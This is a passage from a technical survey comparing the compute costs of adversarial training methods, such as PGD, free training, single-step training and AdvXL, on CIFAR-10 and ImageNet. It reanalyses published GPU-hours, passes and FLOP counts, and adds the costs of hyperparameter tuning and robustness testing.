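which reaches 3.46 when f is about 3.4. If the program loads the next batch in the background instead, f has to be 3.46. Either way, loading a batch would have to take about three and a half times as long as a pass. A single workstation that has to supply four GPUs with ImageNet pictures might be that slow, but Shafahi and colleagues do not break their times down, so this remains a guess.

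If the guess is right, little can be inferred from 3.46 about how long PGD-2 takes relative to standard training, because standard training would have had to wait for the same images. PGD-2 would then have taken at most about 1.5 times as long as standard training on that workstation. Shafahi and colleagues give no time for standard training on ImageNet.

PGD-2 also produced a more robust network, with 36.3% accuracy under a 100-step attack compared with 31.8% for free training. Free training of the larger ResNet-152 reached 36.0%. It took roughly 480 GPU-hours, about 2.4 times as many as free training of ResNet-50, so PGD-2 training of ResNet-50 needed only about 1.4 times as many GPU-hours as free training of ResNet-152.

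### From thirty attack steps to three

Later ImageNet models mostly use one to three attack steps, which is possible partly because ε, the most a colour value may change, is smaller. Xie and colleagues set ε to 16 levels and moved each value one level per step, so a value needed 16 steps to get from its original level to the limit. Shafahi and colleagues set ε to 4 and moved values two levels per step, so they needed two steps. If ε and the step size are both 4, one step is enough, and any further steps correct values that the first one moved in the wrong direction.

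*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the leading earlier ImageNet models with more than 80 million weights, all trained with two or three attack steps. With three steps, the factor K + 1 is only 4. Wong and colleagues used a single step in a 12-hour ImageNet run that took about 49 GPU-hours.

Wang, Li and colleagues also tested how the number of attack steps affects accuracy. Their method, AdvXL, trains first in a long stage on small images with a weak attack, then in a short stage on full-size images with a stronger attack. Using one, two or three steps in the long stage gave 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% accuracy under a 20-step attack. The number of steps mattered more in the short stage, where accuracy was 50.6%, 52.3% and 52.5%. The attack therefore needs to be strong only near the end of training, at least for this network and this ε.

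### The cost of AdvXL's two stages

AdvXL trains vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and process them together. With 16-by-16-pixel patches, a 224-by-224 image has 196 patches and a 112-by-112 image has 49, so a pass on the smaller image takes about a quarter of the arithmetic.

The basic recipe has 200 epochs at 112 pixels with one attack step, then 20 epochs at 224 pixels with three. In full-resolution passes per image, this comes to:

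- 200 epochs × 2 passes × ¼ = 100 for the first stage
- 20 epochs × 4 passes = 80 for the second stage

The second stage has a tenth as many epochs as the first but accounts for 44% of the 180 passes per image. Training for 200 epochs at full resolution with three steps throughout would take 800 passes, 4.4 times as many.

The published compute figures suggest that the second stage was longer than 20 epochs. Wang, Li and colleagues trained ViT-L, a larger network, on 256 million, 789 million and 2.56 billion small images, each time followed by 38.4 million full-size ones. They list the compute as 1.7, 3.4 and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Extrapolating linearly to zero small images gives about 0.9 × 10¹⁹ operations for the second stage, or 53% of the shortest run. On ImageNet, 38.4 million images make 30 epochs, so the second stage would take 120 of 220 passes, or 55%. This fits the published figures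 much better than the 44% that 20 epochs would give.

The text of the paper gives a third value for the second stage, around 60% of the first stage's compute, while the pass count gives 80% for 20 epochs and 120% for 30. The discrepancy does not affect the accuracy results, but it changes the estimated saving. Compared with 200 epochs of full-resolution, three-step training, AdvXL takes 4.4 times less compute if the second stage has 20 epochs and 3.6 times less if it has 30.

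Wang, Li and colleagues also list training on 112-pixel pictures at a quarter of the compute of training on 224-pixel ones, with robust accuracy of 52.5% and 54.5% respectively. Both accuracies include the full-resolution second stage, but the listed compute covers only the first. Adding the second stage, 20 epochs of three-step training, gives totals of 180 and 480 passes, so the smaller pictures reduce compute by a factor of 2.7 instead of 4.

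### The 71.0% model

The largest AdvXL model, ViT-g, has about a billion weights and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model the paper lists. Wang, Li and colleagues first trained it with two attack steps on 5.12 billion image views at 84 pixels, from a dataset of captioned web images. They then used three attack steps on 38.4 million images at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336 pixels. At this scale, the later stages account for only about 9% of the passes, counted in 224-pixel equivalents, because the first stage is so long.

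They report using 6.34 × 10²⁰ operations, about 12 times as many as the best earlier model. They also say that training on all 5.12 billion views at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much compute. Counting passes gives a factor of 19 if full resolution means 336 pixels, but only 8.6 if it means 224 pixels, the size the earlier models used.

The operation counts the paper reports are not comparable with the FLOP counts for CIFAR models. ViT-B, the smallest network in the paper, has about 87 million weights. A forward pass uses each weight roughly once per patch, so a full-size image takes about 17 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition. Over 220 passes for each of 1.28 million images, the total is 4.8 × 10¹⁸ multiplications, and the paper lists 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. These figures agree only if the paper counts each multiplication and its addition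 as one operation and includes only the forward computation in each pass.

Counting additions separately doubles the total, and including the backward passes multiplies it by another 2.3 to 3. For ViT-g, this gives 3.0 to 3.8 × 10²¹ operations, two to three times the estimate for Bartoldson and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 run. The factor of 12 between ViT-g and the best earlier model is still about right, because the same convention applies to both.

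Wang, Li and colleagues do not give GPU-hours for ViT-g, but say that training at this scale can take thousands of GPU-days or TPU-days (TPUs are Google's AI chips). The A100s in the largest CIFAR-10 run of Wang, Pang and colleagues averaged 22 trillion operations per second. At that speed, ViT-g would take 37,000 to 48,000 GPU-hours, or about 1,600 to 2,000 GPU-days. The real figure may well be lower, because large transformers often use a GPU more efficiently than the convolutional networks in that run.

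### What the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 report

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same idea of increasing both image size and attack strength during training. Its model, ΔCLIP, learns to match web images with captions, using two attack steps at 112 pixels, then three at 224 and four at 336. It reached 60.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 by comparing images with the class names, without training on ImageNet labels.

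Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod. The 512 refers to processor cores, and each chip has two, so the run used 256 chips for about 168 hours, or about 43,000 chip-hours. Reading 512 as the number of chips would double that total. There is no fixed rate for converting TPU-hours into GPU-hours, so the run cannot be included in the table above.

Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less compute. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) made CLIP models more robust by fine-tuning them on ImageNet. The smaller model, ViT-B/16, took about 10 hours on one A100, and the larger, ViT-L/14, took six days on four, or 4 × 144 = 576 GPU-hours. These figures exclude CLIP's original training. The method also needs a caption for every training image, and producing these with the larger of two captioning models took about ten days on two A100s, or about 480 more GPU-hours.

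Published descriptions of the strongest models trained on ImageNet labels are less complete. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares human vision with four high-performing robust classifiers, all trained with three attack steps at ε = 4/255. The best, a transformer called Swin-L, trained for 300 epochs and scored 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images. It appears to be the model that Wang, Li and colleagues list at 59.6% on 5,000 images. The choice of images could easily explain a difference of this size.

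Reznik and colleagues describe the attack, the number of epochs and the optimiser, but not the training hardware or hours. The epochs and attack steps imply 300 × 4 = 1,200 passes per image for Swin-L. Wang, Li and colleagues list its compute as 5.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, using a convention that leaves out backward passes and additions. Including them gives 2.4 to 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take 3,000 to 4,000 A100-hours at 22 trillion operations per second. This is another estimate based on the speed of a CIFAR run, and it could be off by a factor of two or more.

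*VanillaBench* covers the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench, whose robust accuracy ranges from about 26% to 64%, and lists what the leaderboard records for each one: accuracy with and without an attack, architecture, place and year of publication, and whether training used extra data. The leaderboard does not record the training cost, the number of attack steps or the hardware.

Limited computing power also restricts which ImageNet results exist. *SORA* tests its single-step method on vision transformers using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of medical images, because there was not enough computing power to use ImageNet. Vision transformers usually do best on large data sets such as ImageNet and generally do worse than convolutional networks on data sets as small as the ones used.

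## Comparing methods at equal robustness: epochs, passes, FLOPs or wall-clock time

Published GPU-hours cannot show which training method needs the least compute, because they come from models of very different robustness. A fair comparison requires training the same network to the same robust accuracy with each method. Wong and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, with a target of 45% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts at ε = 8/255.

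"Fast Is Better than Free" compares PGD-7, free training with eight repeats, and single-step training on PreActResNet-18, using one RTX 2080 Ti. All three methods used a recipe from DAWNBench, a competition to train ordinary networks quickly. The recipe uses 16-bit arithmetic for many operations and a learning rate (the factor that scales each weight update) that rises for the first half of the run and falls to zero in the second.

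This schedule depends on the planned length of the run, so they trained separate networks for a range of lengths instead of stopping one long run when it reached 45%. They trained three networks per length and chose the shortest length whose average met the target.

| Measure | PGD-7 | Free training | Single-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 10 | 80 | 15 |
| Passes per image | 80 | 80 | 30 |
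| Forward units per image, if attack steps skip weight gradients | 170 | 240 | 75 |
| Forward units per image, if they compute them | 240 | 240 | 90 |
| Minutes | 17.49 | 17.44 | 6.34 |

PGD-7 needs the fewest epochs, but single-step training is lowest on every other measure. Free training has by far the most epochs only because Wong and colleagues count each repeat of the data as an epoch. It uses as many passes as PGD-7 and finishes within three seconds of it.

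The tie between PGD-7 and free training probably depends on whether the code computes weight gradients during attack steps. One pass over every image took about 13 seconds with all three methods. Attack steps that skipped these gradients should have been faster, so the program probably computed them. If it had skipped them and the time had fallen in proportion to the arithmetic, PGD-7 would have taken about 12.4 minutes and single-step training 5.3 minutes. Free training would still have taken 17.4 minutes, because it uses the weight gradients from every pass. PGD-7 would then have been clearly faster than free training, and single-step training would have been 2.3 times as fast as PGD-7 instead of 2.8 times.

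The search over run lengths also adds some uncertainty. All three lengths are multiples of five, and if Wong and colleagues tried only such lengths, PGD-7 might have reached 45% in as few as six epochs (10.5 minutes) and single-step training in as few as 11 (4.6 minutes). Single-step training could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.8 times as fast as PGD-7.

### Where the gain from 80 hours to 6 minutes came from

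Wong and colleagues report 6 minutes of training, compared with 80 hours for PGD and 10 hours for free training in earlier work. Most of that speedup came from the new training recipe rather than the weaker attack, since PGD-7 with the same recipe was already 284 times faster than their re-run of the original code. Replacing the seven steps with one made training another 2.8 times faster. Single-step epochs were 4.1 times shorter, but the network needed 1.5 times as many.

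The factor of 284 combines the effects of a smaller network, lower precision, a better learning-rate schedule and an earlier stopping point. Mądry and colleagues trained the original network for 205 epochs and were not looking for the shortest run that would reach 45%.

Free training was 7.4 times as fast as PGD-7 with the older code, but it has no speed advantage with the new recipe. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the learning-rate schedule, which helps free training less than it helps the other two methods.

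They also say that single-step training takes no longer in practice than standard training, although each of its epochs has twice as many passes. They base this on a comparison with the fastest standard training runs in DAWNBench, and their tables include no standard run of PreActResNet-18. At 13.1 seconds per pass, 15 standard epochs would take about 3.3 minutes on their GPU, roughly half the time of the single-step run. The two would take the same time only if the standard network needed about 30 epochs to reach its target accuracy.

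*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ATTA, which saves each image's perturbation at the end of an epoch and starts the next attack from it. The perturbation therefore keeps growing stronger even with one attack step per epoch. On CIFAR-10, training with PGD-10 took 2,027 minutes and reached 47.07% accuracy under a 20-step attack, while ATTA with one step took 134 minutes and reached 50.96%.

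One-step ATTA trained 15 times faster than PGD-10, but ten-step ATTA took 690 minutes, which is 2.9 times faster than PGD-10 at the same number of steps. Shorter training probably explains much of that 2.9-fold difference, because the ATTA runs lasted 40 epochs while the PGD runs used the settings that their original authors recommended. Going from ten steps to one accounts for the remaining factor of 5.1, which is close to the 5.5 expected from the pass count and the 4.6 expected from the arithmetic.

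The same paper shows how the choice of standard run can inflate the ratio of adversarial to standard training time. It lists 55 minutes for standard training on CIFAR-10, which makes PGD-10 training 37 times as long instead of 11. The weight updates alone took 214 minutes in the PGD-10 run, almost four times as long as the whole standard run, so the adversarial run probably had about four times as many epochs.

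### What happens above the target

Wong and colleagues also trained each method for longer with the same recipe:

| Method | Epochs | Minutes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step training | 30 | 12.17 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Free training | 96 | 20.91 | 78.38% | 46.18% |
| PGD-7 | 40 | 68.8 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Doubling the number of epochs improved single-step training by only about one percentage point, while quadrupling it improved PGD-7 by more than five. Of the three methods, only PGD-7 reached 50% in these runs, so the 45% target favours single-step training. A second requirement, such as 80% accuracy on unaltered images, would have ruled out this free-training run.

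Longer single-step training can also fail completely. Wong and colleagues describe catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack but loses its robustness to PGD within a few epochs. When they raised the attack step size from 10 levels to 16, robust accuracy fell from 46.06% to zero. Stopping the run before the collapse gave 40.38%, so the method never reached the 45% target at the larger step size.

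In Pan and Yao's benchmark, which trains ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, a newer single-step method called NuAT reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2,937 seconds, while PGD training reached 44.33% in 6,954 seconds. This supports their conclusion that well-designed single-step methods can match or beat PGD training with much less computation.

But the benchmark also lists PGD training with weight averaging, which tests a running average of the weights instead of the final ones. It reached 50.49% in 7,027 seconds, so averaging added six points for 1% more time. Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method, but the plain PGD entry appears to be an exception. NuAT was still 2.4 times as fast as PGD with weight averaging, but it was 0.4 points less accurate, so it no longer had an advantage in robustness.

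An average over a few runs can also be misleading because it hides how much they vary. In this benchmark, the single-step method of Wong and colleagues averaged 43.09% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points, compared with 0.08 points for plain PGD training. A researcher who needs one network above a given accuracy may have to train several with the less stable method.

### The ImageNet comparison

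On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared single-step training with free training, using a ResNet-50 and four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. At ε = 2/255, the two methods reached almost the same robust accuracy, 43.43% for single-step training and 43.28% for free training. Single-step training took 12.14 hours and free training took 52.20 hours, 4.3 times as long. However, the free-training run used 32-bit arithmetic, while the single-step run used mostly 16-bit.

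| Arithmetic | Free training, hours | Single-step training, hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free training in 32-bit, single-step in mixed precision | 52.20 | 12.14 | 4.3 |
| Both in 32-bit | 52.20 | 14.59 | 3.6 |
| Both in mixed precision | 38.76 | 12.14 | 3.2 |

About a quarter of the apparent advantage disappears when both runs use mixed precision. Wong and colleagues list all these times and note that free training also benefits from lower precision, but their main comparison is between 12 hours and 50 hours.

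Free training takes 92 passes per image and single-step training takes 30, a ratio of 3.1. This is close to the measured time ratio of 3.2, but partly by chance. The single-step run started with small images and moved on to larger ones, so its epochs grew from 20 minutes to 96. The time per pass therefore varied almost fivefold, but its average happened to be close to that of free training.

Free training was also more accurate on unaltered images, by 3.5 points at ε = 2/255 and 5 points at ε = 4/255. At the larger ε, its robust accuracy was slightly higher too, at 31.08% compared with 30.18%. Someone who values accuracy on unaltered images could reasonably decide that the extra hours were worthwhile.

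A comparison can also fix the budget and measure robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues gave free training the same schedule, image sizes and 30 passes per image as single-step training. It reached at most 27.81% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, more than two points below single-step training. They warn that they had not tuned the recipe for free training, so it might do better with 30 passes. If the single-step attack skips the weight gradients, free training used more arithmetic, 90 forward units compared with 75.

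### Passes per image on ImageNet

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compare training costs in passes per image. They test ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with 28.6 million weights, and a version with a different first stage, which they call ConvStem. Their baseline is an earlier recipe by Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal. The accuracies are measured under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, and the forward units assume that attack steps skip the weight gradients.

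| Network and recipe | Epochs | K | Passes per image | Forward units per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, earlier recipe | 110 | 1 | 220 | 550 | 44.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T, new recipe | 50 | 2 | 150 | 350 | 46.5% |
| With ConvStem | 50 | 1 | 100 | 250 | 46.4% |
| With ConvStem | 50 | 2 | 150 | 350 | 47.5% |
| With ConvStem | 300 | 2 | 900 | 2,100 | 49.5% |
| With ConvStem | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 2,700 | 50.2% |

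The new recipe reached higher accuracy with 32% fewer passes and 36% less arithmetic. It trained for 50 epochs instead of 110, but each of its epochs had an additional attack step, so counting only epochs would have exaggerated the saving.

Both counts leave out the standard training that produced the starting weights. The new recipe starts from networks already trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and Singh and colleagues downloaded most of these networks. The published count is fair for anyone who can also download suitable weights. For anyone who has to train them, 70 epochs of standard training would cancel the saving in passes if the earlier recipe started from random weights. For the small ConvStem networks, Singh and colleagues added 100 epochs of standard training of their own, which would bring the 150 passes to 250.

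In the lower rows, going from one attack step to two at 50 epochs takes 50% more passes and adds 1.1 points. Training six times as long with two steps adds another 2.0 points. Adding a third step to that longer run takes a third more passes and adds 0.7 points.

Singh and colleagues also use passes to convert between epoch counts for attacks with different numbers of steps. They equate 50 epochs of two-step training with 75 of one-step or 37.5 of three-step training. Counting FLOPs instead would give 70 and 39, so the choice of unit makes little difference with so few attack steps.

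Training for 300 epochs with three steps takes 1,200 passes, 60% more than the 750 passes needed for 250 epochs with two steps. They mistakenly say that the longer run takes about 40% longer, when in fact the shorter run takes nearly 40% less.

### Checking recent claims of faster training

Ye and colleagues describe their time saving on CIFAR-10 as "nearly" twofold, but the speed-up was only 1.29 times. In the abstract, they write that their method cuts adversarial computation by up to 50%, and in the introduction, by up to threefold. The claims are confusing partly because they sometimes count only the attack and sometimes the whole run.

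Accuracy depends on the rule for choosing which images to attack. Choosing images near the boundary between two classes gave 40.25% accuracy under a 40-step attack, compared with 38.02% for full PGD training. The other rule, based on gradients, gave only 32.19%. The paper does not state which rule was timed.

Their full PGD run is also a weak baseline. Wong and colleagues trained a similar 18-layer network in 69 minutes and reached 50.69% robust accuracy, measured against an attack with more steps and ten restarts. The GPUs may differ, but a better training recipe would probably have saved more time than choosing which images to attack.

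*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes a single-step method, DDG, and states that it needs about a tenth of the computation of two multi-step methods with lower robust accuracy. If those methods use ten attack steps, as is usual on CIFAR-10, a tenth is the ratio of attack steps alone. With weight updates included, they need 5.5 times as many passes and 4.6 times as many FLOPs as DDG for the same number of epochs. The factor could be closer to ten if they also do additional work on each batch or train for longer.

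Asante and colleagues highlight time savings of 56.5% on CIFAR-100 and 50.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, but their method saved only 14% on CIFAR-10.

He and colleagues trained language models to classify text on a shared cluster that assigned them three different types of GPU. Because elapsed times on different GPUs are not comparable, they report their main results in FLOPs per training step. They report an average saving of 29.6% over ordinary adversarial training of the model's hidden layers, with savings of 16%, 32% and 41% for the three models.

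The model that used 41% fewer operations reduced measured time by only 12.7%. It also reduced peak memory by 74%, which neither figure includes.

The models in this comparison were not equally robust. He and colleagues measure the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassifies after an attack. On movie reviews, their more efficient method raised this rate from 2% to 15% for the largest model and from 14% to 33% for the smallest. They acknowledge this loss of robustness. The 29.6% is therefore the saving per training step for a less robust model, and it does not show how much computation the method would need to match the original robustness.

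### When each unit is fair

Epochs are a fair unit when every epoch involves the same work, for example when two runs use the same network and attack but different learning-rate schedules. They become misleading when the attack changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues replace up to 30 of 100 adversarial epochs with standard ones, so their method saves no epochs. With 20 attack steps, replacing 30 epochs saves 29% of the passes, 28% of the FLOPs and 25% of the measured wall-clock time. These savings are similar enough that any of the three units would do here.

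Counting passes works well for comparing methods on one network and one image size, and it makes it easy to give two methods the same budget. *SORA* and an earlier single-step method, N-FGSM, both use two passes per batch, so their accuracies can be compared directly after the same number of epochs. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM. On a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.54%, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM.

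FLOPs are a better measure than passes when the networks differ. Singh and colleagues compare their ConvNeXt-T with RobArch-L, which has 3.6 times as many weights. Both runs used three attack steps. RobArch-L trained for 100 epochs, or 400 passes per image, and reached 48.92%, while ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem trained for 300 epochs, or 1,200 passes, and reached 50.16%. RobArch-L's run used a third as many passes but almost twice as much arithmetic, because a forward pass takes 25.7 billion operations in RobArch-L and 4.6 billion in ConvNeXt-T.

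FLOPs also allow comparisons between runs on different GPUs, as He and colleagues did. The count has to cover the whole run and follow a stated rule for counting attack steps.

Wall-clock time is the best measure when two methods' passes are very different, because it includes everything that slows a run down. Johnson and Rim replace the attack with a single weight-gradient computation through a forward pass that takes much more compute. Counting passes would make their method look equivalent to standard training, so they timed it. It was faster than PGD training with three or more attack steps but slower than PGD training with one or two. They acknowledge that single-step methods still take less compute.

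A reported time is most useful when the measurement conditions are clear. For example, *ExGrad* (2026), whose method subtracts a gradient computed on clean images from the weight update, reports times for WideResNet-28-4 on one H100 with 32-bit arithmetic and batches of 128, averaged over four epochs after a warm-up. These times include data transfer, the ten-step attack and all the updates, but not evaluation or input and output.

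ExGrad's relative training time depends on the baseline. An ExGrad epoch took 1.45 times as long as an epoch of adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the weights as well as the images. Plain PGD training took 0.84 times as long as AWP, so ExGrad took about 1.7 times as long as PGD training.

Elapsed time and GPU-hours can rank two methods in opposite orders. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with ATTA in 97 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti, reaching 43.51% robust accuracy. They compare this with free training, which reached 43.40% in about 50 hours on four P100s. Free training took about half the time but used about twice as many GPU-hours.

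The different GPUs are not the main reason, because free training took Wong and colleagues 52.20 hours on four RTX 2080 Tis, or 209 GPU-hours. GPU-hours are the fairer measure for someone who pays for each processor. Someone who already has four GPUs and a deadline would care more about elapsed time, and would first want to know how well ATTA runs on all four.

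## Costs that the reported training run leaves out

Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.34 minutes with single-step training, but finding the settings for such a short run took longer. They tuned the highest learning rate separately for each method and trained three networks at each of several run lengths. If they had tried only 5, 10 and 15 epochs, these runs would have taken 90 epochs per method, or 38 minutes for single-step training and 157 for PGD-7. Counting them would increase single-step training's speed advantage from 2.8 to 4.1 times, because both methods would have used the same number of trial epochs.

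Counting the search can also change which method uses less compute. Suppose an established method takes 30 GPU-hours per run and works well after two trials, while a new method takes 10 GPU-hours per run but needs ten trials. The new method uses 100 GPU-hours in total, compared with 60 for the established one. It saves compute only if it needs fewer than three times as many trials as the established one.

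The comparison changes if the researcher keeps using the settings. After M further runs, the new method has used 100 + 10M GPU-hours and the other has used 60 + 30M. The totals are equal at M = 2, and from the third further run onwards the new method uses fewer GPU-hours. Whether to count tuning therefore depends partly on how often people will reuse its results.

### How much tuning adversarial training needs

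Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, measured the effect of tuning by trying every combination of settings from a fixed list, an approach that uses most of its GPU-hours on networks that nobody will use. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ResNet-18 on SVHN and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The 19,208 configurations took about 50,000 GPU-hours, an average of 2.6 each.

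The reported training run has a standard phase followed by an adversarial one, and each phase needs a learning rate, a momentum (how much each weight update carries over from earlier ones) and a batch size. With two options for each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations if the phases share their settings and 8 × 8 = 64 if they do not. Each of these can be combined with 2 options for the attack's step size, 5 for the share of training spent on the adversarial phase and 4 for the share of attacked images in each batch, which multiplies the total by 40. Tuning the phases separately increases the number of possible settings from 320 to 2,560.

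Mendes and colleagues report that using separate settings for the standard and adversarial phases can cut the error by up to 80% on clean images and 43% on attacked ones. These figures assume that someone has already run the standard phase with any of the tested settings, including bad ones, and must decide whether to keep them for the adversarial phase. The gains are much smaller when the best separate settings are compared with the best shared ones. The largest is about 30%, and the geometric means are 9% for clean error and 5% for adversarial error.

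All these percentages are relative, so a 5% reduction would lower an error of 50% to 47.5%. That is still enough to affect a comparison between methods. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, the method of Luo and colleagues reached 54.56% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 53.10% for its predecessor, a 3% reduction in error. The tuning gains come from runs of only 16 epochs and may differ in longer training, but a researcher who tunes only one of the methods could easily produce a difference of this size.

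The settings that gained most from separate tuning had lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. Mendes and colleagues suggest that a network already trained on clean images needs only small adjustments to become robust.

### Using weak attacks to search for settings

To reduce the compute needed for the search, Mendes and colleagues test settings with fewer attack steps than the final run will use. This works if settings that do well with a weak attack also do well with a strong one. On ImageNet, the errors after training with 1, 5 or 10 steps all correlated above 0.95 with the errors after training with 20. On the two smaller data sets, the correlations for 5 and 10 steps were always above 0.8. Single-step training was less reliable there, with a correlation as low as 0.53 on SVHN at the larger ε, probably because catastrophic overfitting occurred in some of those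 runs.

On ImageNet, single-step adversarial training took up to 83% less time than 20-step training, five-step training up to 66% less, and ten-step training up to 47% less. The savings predicted from the number of arithmetic operations are 88%, 70% and 47%. The median savings were only 54%, 42% and 28%, because many configurations attacked only some of the images or used standard training for part of the run.

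Researchers let taKG, an optimiser that uses quick trials to decide which longer ones are worth running, vary the number of attack steps as well as the number of epochs. On SVHN, this matched the result of varying only the epochs and was 2.1 times as fast. On ImageNet, it was 1.28 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, the search took 22 hours instead of 32, a saving of 31%, although the researchers report about 40%. Varying only the attack steps worked worse than varying only the epochs.

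The largest speed-up came on SVHN, where single-step training was the worst predictor of 20-step training. A high correlation alone therefore does not predict how much time the method will save. Even a search that is twice as fast requires many trials, and a paper that reports only the final run omits them.

### Keeping the best of several random starts

Training the same network twice with different random starting weights gives slightly different results. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim trained their network from 25 random starts, for up to 70 epochs each, and kept the trained network with the best validation accuracy. They do not say whether they selected the PGD networks in the same way.

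The paper's claim that its method is 8.7 times faster than 40-step PGD training compares single epochs, so it doesn't count repeated runs. An epoch of the method takes 12.7 seconds, so its 25 runs of 70 epochs take 6.2 hours, while one 40-step run of the same length takes 2.1 hours. If each PGD network came from a single run, the 25 runs took almost three times as long as the PGD run. If the PGD networks also had 25 starts, the factor of 8.7 is unchanged.

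Selection can also affect the accuracies. For small perturbations, the robust networks in that comparison differ by one to fourteen test images, and Johnson and Rim say the margins need checking with more random seeds.

If results are normally distributed, the best of 25 runs is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. Plain PGD training varies so little in Pan and Yao's benchmark that keeping the best of 25 runs would add only about 0.16 points. The single-step method of Wong and colleagues is much less stable. Its results are unlikely to be normally distributed, since some runs may collapse, but keeping the best of 25 could raise its score by several points. That score would be accurate for the chosen network, but someone else who trained only once would probably get a lower one.

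### An untuned baseline

A new method can also look good because nobody has tuned the old one. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 PGD training of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout the run. Robust accuracy under a ten-step attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped, but fell to 48.6% by the end. TRADES had reported 56.6%, an apparent gain of eight points over the final PGD result but about the same as the PGD peak.

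Almost all of that gain came from choosing when to stop. When Rice and colleagues trained a network with TRADES to the end, its accuracy also fell, from 55.9% at its best to 49.4%. They then took the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from PGD training of the network design used in the TRADES paper, and tested it with that paper's 20-step attack. It reached 57.7%, slightly more than the TRADES paper had reported.

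"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" also reports results for other ways to prevent robust overfitting, each at the best setting found. At the end of training, two penalties on large weights gave 47.0% and 44.8% robust accuracy, masking part of each image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Stopping early gave 53.1%. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 additional images clearly improved on this, reaching 59.8%.

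Stopping early can save compute as well as improve accuracy. The learning rate dropped again at epoch 150, so the run was at least 50% longer than it needed to be to reach the best checkpoint. But a researcher who does not know the best stopping point in advance has to train past it to identify it.

Giving every method the same settings does not make the comparison fair either. In the TRADES example, training both methods to the end would have hidden how good they were. It would be fairer to give each method the same amount of compute for finding its own settings.

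### The cost of choosing a checkpoint

Rice and colleagues chose their best checkpoints using the test set, which can make results look better than they are. To check this, they held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose a checkpoint with those instead. That PreActResNet-18 checkpoint reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the one chosen using the test set, so the bias was small in this case.

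Choosing a checkpoint requires running attacks that do not train the network. A ten-step attack on 1,000 images takes 20 forward units per image, plus one to check the final prediction. Running this attack after every epoch adds about 2% to the arithmetic of PGD-10 training. Attacking all 10,000 test images instead would add 18%.

Debenedetti and colleagues used a 40-step attack on part of the test set to decide when to stop training, because AutoAttack would have taken too much compute. Their FLOP totals leave out these attacks. The researchers do not say how many images they attacked, but 1,000 images per epoch would add 7% to the compute for PGD-10 training and 32% to that for single-step training. The attacks take the same amount of compute in both cases, so omitting them overstates the proportion of compute that single-step training saves.

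### Testing the finished network

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, note that experts have long recommended at least 1,000 attack steps for testing robustness. They equate one such test on the ImageNet test set with 100 epochs of standard training. The exact figure depends on the number of test images:

| ImageNet images tested | Passes for 1,000 attack steps | Equivalent standard epochs, by passes | Equivalent standard epochs, by arithmetic |
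|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, as on RobustBench | 5 million | 4 | 2.6 |
| 50,000, the validation set | 50 million | 39 | 26 |
| 100,000, the test set | 100 million | 78 | 52 |

The last column assumes that the attack steps skip the weight gradients, so the figure of 100 epochs is somewhat high. Even so, testing can take a substantial share of a project's compute.

Testing can take more compute than training. The 15-epoch single-step run of Wong and colleagues used 30 passes on each of 50,000 images, or 1.5 million image passes. They tested networks with 50 attack steps from each of ten random starts, which takes 5 million passes on 10,000 test images, more than three times as many. Even if the program stops attacking each image as soon as the network misclassifies it, the 45% of images that the network still classifies correctly need all 500 steps, or 2.25 million passes.

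Johnson and Rim report AutoAttack results for four networks at 23 perturbation limits, so their main table required 92 evaluations. They also ran their own PGD attack from 50 starts with 500 steps each, or 25,000 steps per image. If all 10,000 test images went through every step, this check took 250 million passes, compared with about 172 million to train a network for 70 epochs with 40 attack steps.

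Doldo and colleagues found a way to shorten PGD tests without changing their results. With a fixed step size, an attack that cannot succeed often ends up cycling through the same few perturbations. Each perturbation determines the next, so an attack that returns to an earlier one will repeat the cycle forever. Their program stores a hash of each perturbation and stops when a hash recurs. It also stops when the attack succeeds, which several popular attack libraries do not do.

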